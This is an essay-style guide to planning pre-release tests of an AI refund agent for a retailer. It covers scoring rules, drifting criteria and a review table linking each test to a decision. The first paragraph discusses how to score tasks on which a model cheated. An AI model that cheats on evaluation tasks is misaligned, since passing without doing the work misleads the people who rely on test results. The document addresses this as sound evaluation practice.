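People can reasonably prefer different rules for scoring tasks on which a model cheated. A customer who wants working software should count them as failures, because the model didn't deliver it. A developer worried about dangerous abilities has less reason to, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a way to cheat is itself an ability. Publishing the estimate under several rules, as METR did, lets each reader use the one that fits their decision, but the developer still has to say in advance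 which rule applies to its promise.

Criteria can also drift without anyone rescoring a test. Once a date is fixed, the standard is often the easiest thing left to change. In *Is Missile Defense on Target?*, Coyle argued in 2003 that Bush's deadline had "lowered the bar" for what counted as an effective system.

A pass mark written in advance prevents only part of this. The plan also needs rules for awkward cases, such as partial successes, cheating, crashed runs and faulty scorers. The retailer's plan, for example, should specify whether a refund of the wrong amount still counts as a wrong refund if the agent notices and reverses it within a minute. For cases nobody foresaw, someone outside the team that built the agent should choose the rule without knowing how it would affect the decision. If that isn't possible, the report should give the result under each plausible rule.

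### Reviewing the plan before testing starts

Most of these problems are visible on paper, before anyone has spent money on a test. For each planned test, the head of operations and the lead tester ask which result would change which action, and by what date she needs it. The head of operations should answer first, since only she knows what she would do. Applied to an early draft of the retailer's plan, the review might produce this:

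| Planned test | Result that would change the action | Needed by | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 3,000 requests | 1 wrong refund rules out full release; 7 rule out any release | 1 March | Keep |
| 40 wrong refunds planted among those that staff approve | Fewer than 35 caught rules out release with approval above $50 | 1 March | Keep |
| Attack test, ending 13 March | A repeatable method would hold or restrict the release | 14 March | Keep, and postpone the announcement until after the decision |
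| Vendor's customer-service benchmark | None | – | Drop |
| Customer survey, results in April | Poor ratings would stop expansion, but can't affect the first release | Before expansion | Move to the expansion decision |
| Test of 200 requests on last month's version | None, because the model has changed since | – | Drop |

The two of them then read the decision table in the other direction, asking what evidence would justify each action and whether any test in the plan supplies it. This finds missing tests, which a review of the planned ones can't. In the retailer's case, it might show that no test measures how quickly staff would notice a fraud, although the size of the possible loss depends on how quickly they do.

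The review takes an afternoon, and the retailer should repeat the relevant part whenever a test is delayed, the agent changes or someone proposes a new release option. Even a one-week delay can make a useful test finish too late to inform the decision, and a new option can make a previously useless test worth running.

Sometimes the head of operations will find that no test result would change her decision. She may have promised the launch to the board, or the old system may be shutting down on 15 March. The retailer can then move the money it would have spent on tests for the release decision to tests that help engineers choose repairs and to monitoring that can stop the agent early. She should also record her actual reason for releasing, so that nobody later cites the tests as the justification.
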